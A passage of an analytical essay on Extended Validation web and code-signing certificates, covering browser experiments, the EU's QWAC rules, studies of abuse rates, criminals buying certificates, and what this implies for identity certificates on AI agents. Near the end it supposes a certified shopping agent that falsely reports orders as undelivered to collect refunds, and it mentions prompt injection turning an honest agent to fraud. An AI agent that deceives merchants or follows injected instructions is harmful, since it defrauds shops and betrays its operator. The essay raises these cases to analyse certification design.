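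Thompson and colleagues also looked separately at the 20 most visited EV sites, using three measures for each. Sixty comparisons should produce about three significant results by chance, and they found six. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, one remained significant. On that site, users who weren't shown the name made an average of 14.31 visits in the period, 23% fewer than the 18.57 made by users who were.

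This is the best evidence that the EV display mattered to anyone, and it is at least suggestive, since five of the six results were falls in visits. But the visit counts didn't adjust for how much each group browsed overall, and a fall in visits to an honest site isn't the protection EV was meant to offer. The researchers withheld the sites' names, so outsiders can't check what was unusual about this site.

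The experiment has other limits, most of which Thompson and colleagues acknowledge. Users might have reacted in ways that Chrome didn't record, such as by typing in a throwaway password. Most of the measures pooled all EV sites, which could hide an effect on a few of them. A missing name might be more useful when something else is wrong, because it could prompt a visitor to examine a strange web address more closely.

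The experiment also differed from a real attack because Chrome removed the name from every EV site at once, while a fraudster's copy would lack it when the customer's other EV sites still had it. That contrast might be easier to notice, although the customer would have to remember which sites normally showed a name. Google also had its own reasons to remove the feature it was testing, and no outsider could repeat the test. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than anything that came before, because it observed ordinary behavior and its results on forms were precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect.

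### A PayPal page from Mexico

The EV display included a country code next to the company's name. A researcher had recently obtained an EV certificate for a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company, and Thompson and colleagues wanted to know whether users would notice a company with the same name from another country. They couldn't show false information to real Chrome users, so they surveyed 592 Americans, who saw a PayPal login page, and 650 people in Britain, who saw an HSBC one. The display had the right country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil.

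The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Depending on the version, 56% to 68% of American participants and 44% to 56% of British participants were "very comfortable". No more than 8% of those shown any version mentioned that the code looked strange. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

When people explained why they felt comfortable, many American participants said they knew the site, and many British participants mentioned the padlock. One person praised the amount of white space. Only 1% or 2% mentioned the EV name in any version.

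A second survey, of 595 people, compared two versions of Safari. The older one showed the company's name in place of the web address, and the newer one showed the domain in green. Respondents were about equally comfortable with both. But 13% of the Americans who explained their feelings about the older version complained that they couldn't see the address, compared with 4% for the newer one.

The address didn't protect people very well either. In a third survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page whose address belonged to TinyURL, a link-shortening service. When asked to identify the site, 85% answered Google. The researchers tried seven designs for the address bar and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt logging in.

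The participants saw screenshots and had no passwords at stake. Thompson and colleagues argue that people would be even less attentive in ordinary life, because nobody asks them how comfortable they feel before they log in. That seems right to me for a familiar site, though someone about to send their savings to an unfamiliar one might look more carefully.

The paper recommends active warnings over passive signs of safety, which fits Jackson and colleagues' findings on lookalike domains. A warning appears when something is wrong, whereas an EV name protects visitors only if they notice when it is missing.

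### Browsers take the name away

Apple acted first, removing the company name from Safari in 2018 with iOS 12 and macOS 10.14. O'Brien announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* on August 8, 2019, that Chrome 77 would move the name into Page Info. Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues report in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* that all major browsers, including Firefox, had removed their EV indicators by 2020.

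O'Brien's main reason was research in which users didn't seem to make safer choices, such as withholding a password, when the display changed or disappeared. He also said that the name took up valuable screen space and could be confusing, and that Chrome was moving toward treating a secure connection as normal instead of highlighting it. The experiments hadn't tested these other reasons.

The name was still available in Page Info, but few people open it. During the 2019 experiment, 4.65% of users who could see the name opened Page Info at least once, compared with 0.45% of users who couldn't.

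### The EU asks for it back

While browser makers were removing names, the European Union was working on a law to require them. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification and related services, eIDAS, had created the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC). Like an EV certificate, a QWAC links a website to a person or organization. Governments supervise QWAC issuers, and the law sets rules for their liability. Few websites adopted QWACs, which were used mostly in financial services, outside web browsers.

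On June 3, 2021, the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognize QWACs and display their identity information in a user-friendly way. The resulting law, Regulation 2024/1183, is dated April 11, 2024.

Supporters of the display mostly argued from rights. Bailey (2022), in slides for a forum of the EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted the Commission's assessment that QWACs exist to enforce a "right to know" who is behind a website. In the same assessment, the Commission complained that browsers had made the certificates unusable by refusing to show them. European Signature Dialog (2023), which represents European issuers, objected that browser makers were imposing their own policy preferences in place of EU rules that protect citizens. Bundesdruckerei, the German state-owned printer of identity documents, similarly complained about the market power of Google and Mozilla.

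One of opponents' two objections was about security. The law would give governments a say in which issuers a browser had to accept, and browser makers wanted to keep the power to reject an issuer they thought unsafe. More than 500 scientists and several campaign groups signed an open letter against the draft in 2023.

The other objection was that the display wouldn't work. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) argues from years of experience against showing users more security information. The organization preferred secure defaults, with an alert only when something goes wrong. Mozilla went further and argued that certificates of this type wrongly convince people they are safe on a site, according to a 2021 report in Biometric Update.

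The two sides reached something like a compromise on the security objection. A website can use an ordinary certificate to encrypt the connection and a separate, linked QWAC to state its identity. The browser can then show that identity without trusting the QWAC's issuer to secure the connection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) allows this arrangement and leaves browser makers free to protect web traffic as they think best. Its list of technical standards applies from January 6, 2027.

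Firefox already complies by displaying QWACs, which Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) list among the new features of Firefox 153, released on July 21, 2026. The change doesn't affect Firefox on Android, according to the Mozilla developer keeler in *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. For Chrome, the Chromium source code change *VerifyQWACs* adds an icon and text for these certificates to Page Info when a feature switch is on.

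The experiments are good evidence against one argument for the law, that displaying a name will protect people who aren't looking for it. They are much weaker evidence against the right to know, because none of the studies followed a customer who needed the name after a purchase had gone wrong.

That customer needs a display that is easy to find, even if it isn't prominent. Mozilla put Firefox's display in the panels that open from the address bar, so users have to click to see it. If people open those panels about as rarely as Chrome users opened Page Info when no name was visible, fewer than one in a hundred will see a QWAC in any two-week period. The law may therefore give a determined customer a name without changing how anyone else browses.

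The new display could also repeat EV's trouble with grades. According to Dikshit and colleagues, the identity checks behind a QWAC range from close to EV to what may be weaker than organization validation. When they wrote, they knew of no official guidance on how browsers should show a QWAC or how to distinguish a strong check from a weak one. If browsers use one label for all QWACs, even the people who click won't learn how carefully the issuer checked.

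### Stated trust and actual choices of AI agents

Software will read most agent certificates, but people will see some. A manager choosing a sales tool can find the AIUC-1 trustmark in the STAR registry, and a shopper may see a badge on an assistant that offers to buy things. How could we tell whether these labels work?

Asking people whether they would trust a certified agent more is the cheapest method and the least useful. In the Firefox study, 22 people wanted the three green lights, but only three used them. Most people in Google's surveys said they felt comfortable whatever the display looked like. A survey that finds higher trust in certified agents may only show that people approve of certification. It would be better to record which agent people give their payment card to and how much they let it spend.

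A certification scheme can change how people act without helping them tell sound agents from unsound ones. Suppose that 60% of shoppers accept a sound agent and 40% accept an unsound one that looks much the same. After a certification scheme starts, the figures rise to 70% and 50% because people assume that somebody is checking. Vendors would be delighted, but the gap between the two agents would still be 20 points. Something like this happened to the trained group in 2006, who accepted more real pages and more fakes. Biddle and colleagues had a related worry about EV, citing a view that its purpose was to get more shoppers to complete their purchases, whether or not that was good for the shoppers.

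An experiment on agent labels has to include bad agents, some with no label and some with a copied label. The label is informative if it widens the gap between how often people accept good agents and how often they accept bad ones.

Although warnings have succeeded, an app that interrupts the user whenever an agent has no certificate would be a bad idea while few agents have one. If 5% of sound agents held certificates, the app would warn people about the other 95%, and they would soon learn to click past the warnings. A warning that an issuer has revoked an agent's certificate doesn't have this problem, because it appears only when someone has found a reason to revoke it.

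The EV experiments are a weaker guide to how business buyers behave. A bank's purchasing staff might spend weeks choosing a supplier, and reading documents is part of their job. To test a certificate on such buyers, a researcher could give each one files on the same two vendors, add the certificate to one file at random, and record which vendor the buyer picked and whether the buyer asked to see the test results.

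## Whether the higher tier separated honest sites from dishonest ones

The browser experiments show that few people acted on the EV name, but they don't show whether acting on it would have been wise. If honest companies bought EV certificates and criminals didn't, a careful shopper or a browser could have used the tier to avoid fraud even if everyone else ignored it. CAs made this argument, with figures to support it, when browsers dropped the display.

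### When a costly label sorts applicants

In his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof explained why an honest seller would pay for such a label. His example was used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers can't see. Buyers offer only what an average car is worth, so people with good cars keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer still less. An honest online shop has a similar problem, because shoppers who can't tell it from a swindler hesitate to buy from either. The shop would pay for a label that set it apart, but a swindler might pay for the same label.

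Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a costly signal can separate honest applicants from dishonest ones. Buying the signal must be worthwhile only for the honest applicants. In Spence's example, everyone who gets an education earns the same higher wage, but less able workers need more effort to get it. With certificates, the cost may be the same for everyone while the gain differs. A certificate then separates applicants only if its price is more than a dishonest applicant would gain from it and less than an honest one would.

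Suppose an EV certificate costs a shop $700 a year, including staff time. Harbour Books has 40,000 visitors a year, and a fraudulent bookshop has 2,000 before someone shuts it down. Of the visitors who look at the label, one in twenty places an order because of it. An extra order earns Harbour Books $5 and the fraudster $60, since the fraudster never ships anything.

| Visitors who look at the label | Harbour Books' gain | Fraudster's gain | Who would pay $700 |
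|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $60 | Neither |
| 10% | $1,000 | $600 | Only Harbour Books |
| 50% | $5,000 | $3,000 | Both |

At $700, the label separates the two shops only if between 7% and about 12% of visitors look at it. If half of them look, the price has to be between $3,000 and $5,000 to separate the shops. If the fraudster could take $120 from each victim instead of $60, he would gain more than Harbour Books however many visitors looked, so no price would keep him out and still admit Harbour Books.

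When 1% of visitors look at the label, no fraudster buys a certificate, but only because the label is nearly worthless. Harbour Books has no reason to buy one either, unless a company policy requires it or a salesperson is persuasive. If some honest companies buy certificates for reasons like these, only honest sites will have the label, but that will be little evidence of how well the checks work.

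Checks can also create risks that fall mostly on dishonest applicants, such as prison for someone whose real name is in the CA's file. This is the best argument for EV, because such risks can deter a criminal who could easily afford the fee.

A certifier's interests also affect how much its certificates reveal. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) found that, under fairly general conditions, a certifier without competitors makes the most profit by revealing only that a seller meets some minimum standard. Buyers assume the worst about sellers without a certificate, so even good sellers will pay for one that reveals very little. In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal more.

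*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) derives a test of whether a label is informative. Let *t* mean that a site is trustworthy and *s* that it has the seal. By Bayes' rule, P(*t*|*s*) = P(*s*|*t*)P(*t*)/P(*s*). This is greater than P(*t*), a shopper's estimate before seeing the seal, only if trustworthy sites have the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. Equivalently, sites with the seal must be trustworthy more often than sites without it. A study that covers only sites with the seal can't test either condition.

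### The Georgia Tech count

The most widely advertised study of EV and crime looked only at EV sites. Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, took 2,604,344 domains with EV certificates and searched for them in three kinds of records:

- Posts in criminal marketplaces and forums mentioned 3 of the domains.
- Two public blocklists, with 90,953 domains between them, included 108.
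- Malicious programs in Georgia Tech's collection had contacted 271.

That makes 382 domains, or 0.0147% of the total. Saltaformaggio and Konte nevertheless concluded that the probability was less than 0.013%, which no sound test could have supported because it is lower than the rate they observed.

The mistake was a sign error. The paper tested the hypothesis that the true rate was at least 0.013%, to be rejected if the observed rate was far enough below that figure. At exactly 0.013%, about 339 domains would have matched. The actual count was 382, about 2.36 standard errors higher. But the paper subtracted the observed rate from the hypothetical one instead of the reverse, and reported the resulting score of −2.35 as strong evidence that the rate was below 0.013%. Reaching that conclusion at the chosen significance level would have required 295 matches or fewer.

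The error is small in practice, the difference between one domain in 7,700 and one in 6,800. Sectigo's *New Research on EV SSL Security from Georgia Tech* repeats the "less than 0.013 %" figure, which the study doesn't establish. Sectigo's headline claim that EV domains are 99.99% free of online crime is correct as a rounding of 99.985%.

The count could also be too high or too low. It could be too high because malicious programs often contact popular sites that have nothing to do with the crime, and the 271 matches include domains belonging to Apple and Symantec. Excluding all 271 would lower the rate to 0.0043%. It could be too low because Sectigo reports that the EV domains went back to 2010, while the blocklists changed daily. A scam that held an EV certificate in 2012 could easily have dropped off the blocklists by 2019.

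Even the three forum cases were mixed. One domain belonged to a suspected Ponzi scheme and another to an encrypted email service whose founder was active on the forums. The third was a Bank of Montreal recruitment site, which seems to have been a target of fraud rather than a source.

The bigger problem is that Saltaformaggio and Konte didn't run the same search on domains without EV. Most domains of any kind never appear on a blocklist, so 99.985% could be better than, the same as or worse than the rate for domains without EV. The study therefore can't show that EV was informative by Edelman's test.

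The study also didn't cover phishing, the crime EV was most supposed to discourage. Tim Callan of Sectigo acknowledged this in the company's podcast *Root Causes 32* (2019). Yet Sectigo announced in a press release, *Study Finds 99.99 Percent Probability That Websites with Company-Branded Address Bars*, that the research confirmed a much lower chance of falling victim to malware or phishing. Because Sectigo sells EV certificates and helped pay for the study, there is good reason to check the arithmetic, though the funding doesn't make the count wrong.

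### Phishing sites in each tier

Employees of Entrust Datacard and Comodo, two CAs that sold EV, had already made the missing comparison for phishing in *Relative Incidence of Phishing Among DV, OV, and EV Encrypted Websites* (Bailey, Hall and colleagues, 2018). Over one month they collected 171,382 suspected phishing records and found 69,486 of them on Google's list of dangerous sites. Of those, 6,020 had a valid certificate. The table compares these with the number of valid certificates in each tier.

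| Tier | Phishing sites | Valid certificates | Phishing sites per 100,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV | 6,009 | 27,822,384 | 21.6 |
| OV | 8 | 1,480,294 | 0.5 |
| EV | 3 | 195,409 | 1.5 |

EV passes Edelman's test here, since phishing was about 14 times as common per certificate in the lowest tier as in EV. But OV's rate was lower still, at about a third of EV's. With so few cases, the difference between OV and EV could easily be due to chance, as Bailey and colleagues recognized. Still, the data give no sign that EV's extra checks and higher price produced a group of sites with less phishing than OV's ordinary check of the organization did.

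A phisher who paid for OV would have gotten only the same padlock as a DV site, so we would expect almost no phishers to use OV even if its checks were poor.

The three EV cases probably involved hacked sites rather than phishers who had fooled a CA. Bailey and colleagues report that phishing content on an EV site was generally the result of a hack, and that the owner typically didn't know about it. The EV rate may therefore reflect how well companies protected their servers more than how well CAs screened applicants.

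*Certified Phishing* (Drury and Meyer, 2019), a larger study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, compared almost 10,000 certificates from phishing sites with almost 40,000 from benign ones. Callan says that 0.4% of the phishing certificates and 7% of the benign ones were EV, and argues that EV is therefore a strong sign of a legitimate site.

To apply those shares, suppose that 1% of the sites a person reaches through unexpected emails are phishing sites. The chance that a site is phishing falls to about 0.06% if it has EV, and rises to only 1.07% if it doesn't, because 93% of the benign sites had no EV either. So EV could reassure someone on an honest site, but its absence was almost useless as a warning to someone on a dishonest one.

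The gap in EV use between benign and phishing sites depends on which benign sites are compared. EV made up 0.7% of all valid certificates in Bailey and colleagues' figures, so a benign group with 7% probably included unusually many large commercial sites. If the benign share were 0.7%, the gap from phishing's 0.4% would be much smaller. Drury and Meyer concluded that it was generally impossible to tell phishing sites from benign ones by the content of their certificates alone.

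Newer studies have similar findings. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared Danish phishing domains with both popular and little-visited ones. Several features distinguished the phishing domains from the popular ones, but the little-visited domains often looked like the phishing ones, and no single feature reliably indicated phishing. A rule based on certificates would therefore be likely to misjudge a small, honest shop.

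In *Characterizing the Trust Dilemma*, Lindkvist, Petersson and colleagues studied 500 domains in each of four harmful categories. Phishing domains used DV certificates more than any other group. Domains that spread fake news or malware resembled benign ones in most security features. So a pattern that holds for phishing may not extend to other kinds of harm.

### A second Stripe

Population figures can't show how hard it was for a determined person to get an EV certificate. Two researchers found out by applying.

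Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payments company of the same name is in Delaware, and each US state keeps its own company register. Bram.us quotes Carroll as saying that forming the company and getting the extended validation certificate took less than an hour of work and about $177. According to Willison, in *Extended Validation is Broken*, the company cost $100 and the certificate $77. Safari then showed the company's name in place of the web address, and Carroll pointed out that an attacker therefore wouldn't need a convincing domain.

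All the information in the certificate was true. Comodo revoked it in March 2018, about four months after issuing it, according to Carroll. Helme, a security researcher, paid for a replacement from GoDaddy, which revoked it within about a day. GoDaddy recorded the reason as "cessationOfOperation", although Carroll was still running the site.

The second certificate set off an argument on a Mozilla mailing list. In *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, Hardeman (2018) was "aghast" that another CA had issued one and thought that CAs were damaging their own premium product. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on certificates for Chrome, answered that the information was accurate and the CA had followed the rules. Eric Mill asked why the payments company deserved the name more than Carroll's company.

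The dispute was about the word "misleading". The CA/Browser Forum's rules required a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the CA found any information in it "inaccurate or misleading". Wayne Thayer of Mozilla argued that the CAs had done what this rule required, because the demonstration was meant to show that users would be misled. Hardeman agreed that most people who had heard of Stripe would expect the payments company. Sleevi replied that the full certificate identified the right company, and that the confusion might come from browsers that displayed only part of it.

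Sleevi's argument fits the rule's wording better, because the rule concerns information in the certificate. Hardeman was probably right about what shoppers would think. But a CA that protected them by refusing the second Stripe a certificate would have to decide which company had the better claim to the name, and the famous one would usually win. Sleevi noted that domain name disputes have a formal procedure for this, while the CAs had nothing comparable.

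Comodo CA (2018) eventually apologized. It explained that an employee had revoked the certificate because Carroll had chosen the name for its potential to confuse and because he had published what looked like a copy of the Stripe site. Senior managers then decided that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with the certificate. The company offered him a new one and promised to train its staff to focus on deceptive, criminal or harmful use of similar names.

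That is a reasonable policy, but it requires judging conduct, which a CA can usually do only after the harm is done. Hardeman wanted to go further, extending EV from identity to a "signaled commitment of legitimate intent", with CAs policing how holders used their certificates. This would have made EV a claim about behavior.

### A company called Identity Verified

James Burton (2017), in *First part of phishing with EV*, describes forming a British company through an agent for less than £40. Burton named it "Identity Verified" to reassure visitors without copying anyone. As far as Burton knew, nobody checked any identification. Burton then added a mobile number to the company's entry in Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial database that certificate authorities consult.

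Symantec issued an EV certificate in a little more than a day as part of a free 30-day trial, so Burton paid nothing for the highest tier beyond the cost of forming the company. Comodo refused an application for the same name. It later issued a certificate through a reseller within hours and soon revoked it, according to Burton's *Final part of phishing with EV*. Comodo explained that users could easily misinterpret the name.

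Rowley (2017), in *Obtaining an EV cert for phishing*, explains how Burton's application was approved. Symantec confirmed the company in the official register, found a telephone number in an independent database and called it, and Burton answered. Rowley, who worked for the CA DigiCert, blamed the British government for registering a company with a false address. Markham (2017), of Mozilla, pointed out that Burton had used a real address and had only claimed that a false one would also have worked.

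The telephone check shows how a sound procedure can become circular. The EV rules required the CA to get the applicant's number from an outside database so that it wouldn't have to rely on the applicant's word, but the database listed whatever number the applicant had given it. A CA could have the same problem if it checks an agent's operator against a registry that operators fill in themselves.

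Both demonstrations were limited because Carroll and Burton used their real identities and defrauded no one. Callan argues that any fraud by Carroll would have been trivially easy to trace. Burton would reply that a criminal could buy a stolen identity for a few pounds.

### EV certificates for sale

Researchers at Georgia State University tested whether criminals could pay to get past the checks. Between December 2018 and August 2019, they contacted two vendors who advertised on underground markets (Maimon, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*).

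The first vendor offered a website with an EV certificate for $200 to $400. It delivered a site with a DV certificate and promised the EV certificate after the next payment, but disappeared once the researchers paid.

The researchers gave the second vendor a company name and a web address, and later access to the site's email server. Within days they received genuine registration papers for a company that did no business, and the company was soon listed in Dun & Bradstreet. A CA then issued the certificate. They repeated the process until they had three valid EV certificates from two leading CAs, for a British shop, a British payday lender and an American lender.

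The vendor advertised certificates for shops at $1,000 to $1,500 but said the real price was higher. The quotes for lenders were $10,000 to $15,000 in Britain and $6,000 to $8,500 in the United States. Carroll had paid $177 under his own name. The difference, perhaps $1,000 for a shop, covers the vendor's work and profit, but it is also a rough estimate of what it cost to keep one's own name out of the CA's file.

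This quantifies the deterrent that Callan described. An extra $1,000 per site would be ruinous for someone who sets up hundreds of phishing sites and abandons each within days, but someone planning to steal $50,000 through a fake lender might be able to afford even $15,000. EV's checks probably kept out cheap, automated fraud but were a much weaker barrier to a well-financed criminal with a particular target.

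Three purchases from one vendor show that someone could make a business of beating the EV checks, but they are too few to tell us how many criminals bought EV certificates. The vendor boasted of many completed projects, which the researchers could not confirm.

### How TRUSTe's seal attracted the wrong sites

EV certified identity, whereas the seals Edelman studied were closer to a claim about conduct. Companies such as TRUSTe (which a US regulator later took action against) let websites display a seal on their sign-up and checkout pages to show that the sites treated customers' personal information properly. Edelman looked at about half a million popular sites and compared those that had seals with those that didn't.

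The measurements came from SiteAdvisor, a company with Edelman on its advisory board. Its software gave a different email address to each web form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and looked for spyware.

Of 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. A shopper would therefore have been safer choosing sites without the seal. The difference remained significant after Edelman adjusted for sites' popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail.

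Trust labels tend to attract those who most need to look trustworthy, a problem called adverse selection. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal but relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. The fee evidently didn't keep bad sites out. A site that makes money from every email address it collects can gain more from a seal than an honest site does. When it does, any fee high enough to deter it will also deter the honest site.

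The share of TRUSTe members that were untrustworthy also rose over time, from none of the first 61 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are approximate because Edelman judged the early members by their later behavior. He attributes the rise to shoppers learning slowly, which let worse sites profit for years from the good reputation that the first members, which were respectable companies, had given the seal.

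TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid spyware or heavy email, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests while meeting all the seal's requirements. But SiteAdvisor applied the same tests to sites without the seal, so general harshness wouldn't explain the gap. Any shoppers who took the seal as a sign of good conduct could also be misled by a site that met its narrow rules.

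A competing seal, BBBOnLine, investigated applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local business bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. In the data, 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate associates the seal with lower trustworthiness. BBBOnLine also grew slowly. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

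### Two readings of a low abuse rate

Few EV sites were criminal, and TRUSTe's experience shows that a certification scheme can turn out otherwise. The checks may have kept criminals out, or criminals may have had no use for a tier that nobody looked at.

In the model, a criminal stays away when the certificate costs more than it brings in. That can happen because the cost is high or because the gain is low, and the abuse rate is the same in both cases. But if the label later becomes more valuable, strong checks would keep working, while a tier that was clean only because it was useless would start to attract criminals.

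Some evidence supports the first reading. A DV certificate was free and anonymous, while an EV certificate required money and a registered company. Comodo refused Burton once. The Georgia State researchers had to pay a specialist, and one of the two they approached couldn't or wouldn't deliver.

The evidence for the second reading seems stronger to me. Hiding the EV name from Chrome users had no detectable effect on how often they submitted forms, so a fraudster had little to gain by displaying one. OV was at least as clean as EV, despite weaker checks and no mark of its own. The strongest evidence is that only 8.7% of the confirmed phishing records in Bailey and colleagues' data had any valid certificate. Phishers had little reason to buy an expensive certificate if most of them were managing without even a free one.

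The padlock is a useful precedent because its early record as a sign of honesty depended on conditions that later changed. Helme argues that people trusted it too much for years because certificates were expensive and hard to get. Once certificates were free and browsers began to treat them as standard, phishing sites adopted them too, and the padlock stopped being a sign of honesty.

A third possibility is that the companies that bought EV, such as banks and large retailers, rarely turn criminal and would have been honest without it. In that case, the tier was a fair guide to which sites were honest but did little to keep dishonest ones out.

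CAs could have helped settle the question by publishing how many EV applications they refused for suspected fraud. A large number would mean that criminals wanted the tier and the checks stopped them. None of these studies had such figures. Researchers could also look at a market where the tier was worth more to criminals, such as the one for EV certificates for signing software, which underground vendors also sold.

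### An agent operator with a clean file

Gervase Markham suggested a scenario in which a dishonest site impersonates no one and its EV certificate is accurate throughout. A new internet shop gets the certificate before Christmas, takes people's money for a week and disappears before anyone realizes that nothing is shipping.

An operator could do the same with an AI agent. Suppose Quayside Deals Ltd is a real company with an office, a bank account and a working telephone. A CA completes every check and issues Quayside's shopping agent the highest-tier identity certificate. The agent orders books from Harbour Books and dozens of other shops, falsely reports that they never arrived, and collects refunds. The CA has made no mistake and Harbour Books knows which company it is dealing with, but it is still cheated.

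An honest operator's agent could cause similar trouble if a prompt injection attack made it place fraudulent orders under the operator's certificate. Most phishing on EV sites likewise seems to have happened after outsiders took over honest companies' servers. More thorough checks on the operator would not prevent either kind of attack.

Harbour Books can still learn from the certificate whom to pursue. That is useful if Quayside has assets and a director who can be found, but much less so if it is a shell company from a vendor like the one in the Georgia State study. Revoking the certificate would stop the agent, but if a new company and certificate cost about as much as Carroll's did, the operator could be back for less than $200.

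Software can read the certificate on every order, so the case of agents resembles the bottom row of the worked example's table, where half of the visitors check the certificate and the fraudster buys one too. At $60 per fraudulent order, a $700 certificate pays for itself after 12 orders. A fraudulent agent can reach that number faster than a fraudulent website, because it can visit 12 shops in a few minutes instead of waiting for 12 victims to arrive.

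A deposit would work better than a higher fee, which would drive away small honest operators first. Dishonest operators would be more likely to lose the deposit. A $5,000 deposit would cost an honest operator $200 a year if the money could otherwise earn 4%, while a dishonest one with an even chance of getting caught could expect to lose about $2,500. The deposit would have to grow with the amount the agent may spend, and someone would have to decide which complaints were justified.

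A payment company could test whether an identity tier for agents was working by comparing fraud per thousand orders among certified and uncertified agents. It would need to match operators by size and age so that large, established companies didn't make certification look more effective than it was. It would also have to keep measuring after shops began treating certified agents better.

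## What happened when software or a purchasing rule read the tier

Shoppers ignored the EV name in the address bar, but most agent certificates will be read by programs and purchasing departments. A program reads whatever its developers tell it to read, and a purchasing department can refuse a supplier whose paperwork is missing. The browser experiments may therefore be the wrong precedent.

Code signing is a closer comparison. A software publisher signs a program with a code-signing certificate so that a computer can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. CAs sold these certificates in a standard grade and an EV grade, and for several years Windows treated the two differently without the user having to notice anything.

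### Instant reputation for EV-signed programs

SmartScreen is the part of Windows that checks a downloaded program before it runs. It allows programs with a good reputation, blocks known malicious ones, and shows a warning for any it doesn't recognize. A new program from an honest publisher also triggers the warning, so some customers will give up on running it.

In August 2012, Symantec and DigiCert began selling EV code-signing certificates. Microsoft announced the same day that programs signed with them could have a good reputation immediately, even if SmartScreen had no record of the program or its publisher. Its reasons were that the CA checked the publisher's identity more rigorously and that the publisher had to keep its private key on a hardware device, which made the key harder to steal. Microsoft also said that it would monitor EV-signed programs, and that a publisher caught distributing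 malicious code would lose its reputation. One reader commented that CAs had found another way to "gouge customers".

SmartScreen met the two conditions that the EV display had failed, because it detected the tier every time and treated programs differently based on it. But the EV certificate still only identified the publisher, and SmartScreen used it to predict whether a program was safe.

That was reasonable in 2012. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research which found that most certificates on malware between 2003 and 2014 belonged to real software companies and had later been compromised. Keeping keys on hardware defends well against theft, but it doesn't stop a criminal from applying for a certificate under a false name and receiving the hardware in the mail.

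By 2017, criminals seem to have switched to getting certificates under false names. Kozák and colleagues collected 14,221 pieces of correctly signed malware and extracted 1,163 certificates from them. About half of the certificates had signed at least one malicious file with a trusted timestamp, which shows when the file was signed. Of those, around 45% had signed malware within a month of being issued. Thieves would be about as likely to steal a key late in its life as early, so this much abuse in the first month suggests that many of the certificates were issued directly to criminals.

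### What criminals paid

Kozák and colleagues also searched 28 forums for certificate sellers and found four leading vendors, two of which offered EV certificates. One vendor opened an online shop, and the researchers checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop sold 41 standard certificates for a total of $16,150, often within a day of listing them. Five certificates in the malware collection probably came from this shop, because they matched its CA, its publishers' country and its restocking dates.

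Sellers put phrases such as "bypass SmartScreen" in the titles of their posts. One charged $400 for a standard certificate and $800 for one that already had a good SmartScreen reputation. Another seller said that building that reputation required installing harmless programs signed with the certificate on 2,000 to 3,000 Windows 10 computers.

EV certificates cost $2,500 to $3,000, several times as much as standard ones. If reputation was worth about $400, it explains only part of the difference. EV certificates had other uses, such as signing drivers, the low-level software that runs hardware. They were also scarcer, which Kozák and colleagues attribute to the stricter checks. So the checks made EV certificates harder for criminals to get, at least enough to raise the price, but didn't stop the sales.

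Later prices come from a leak of almost 200,000 chat messages from the Black Basta ransomware gang, published in February 2025. Walton (2025), in *Code-signing certificate abuse in the Black Basta chat leaks*, quotes an October 2023 conversation in which one of the gang's leaders puts the cost of an EV certificate at $4,000 and the cost of sending out 1,000 copies of the malware at $500. When another member asks what would happen without a certificate, the leader answers that it would be better not to send anything.

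The certificate therefore cost eight times as much as sending the malware, but only $4 a copy. It paid for itself if it brought in one extra victim worth more than $4,000, and ransomware gangs routinely demand far more than that from a company. An honest developer with a few hundred customers might struggle to justify the same sum. In the signaling model, this means the certificate was worth more to the criminal than to many honest applicants, so any fee high enough to keep criminals out would have kept out many honest applicants too.

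Walton's list of the gang's certificates has about 40 entries, and the gang's own numbering went up to 101. The names on the certificates include Freeze Me Ltd, Soft Blanket and Kim Chick Sexing. In a separate example, a fake copy of Adobe Photoshop carried the signature of Just Add Water Italian Pizza Bread Pasta Mix Ltd. A person who stopped to think would wonder why a pasta company was publishing Photoshop. Software that checks only whether a signature is valid won't detect the mismatch, although a developer could program it to compare the signer's name with the product's.

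By 2026, some criminals paid to have their malware signed instead of buying certificates themselves. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that sold this service. Customers uploaded their files to a website at first, and later to virtual machines that the group supplied. The group created more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's signing service, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) puts the group's proceeds in the millions of dollars.

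| When | What was for sale | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Standard certificate | $350–$500 | Kozák and colleagues |
| 2017 | Standard certificate with a SmartScreen reputation | $800 | Kozák and colleagues |
| 2017 | EV certificate | $2,500–$3,000 | Kozák and colleagues |
| 2023 | EV certificate | $4,000 | Walton |
| 2026 | Plan with a signing service | $5,000–$9,000 | Microsoft |

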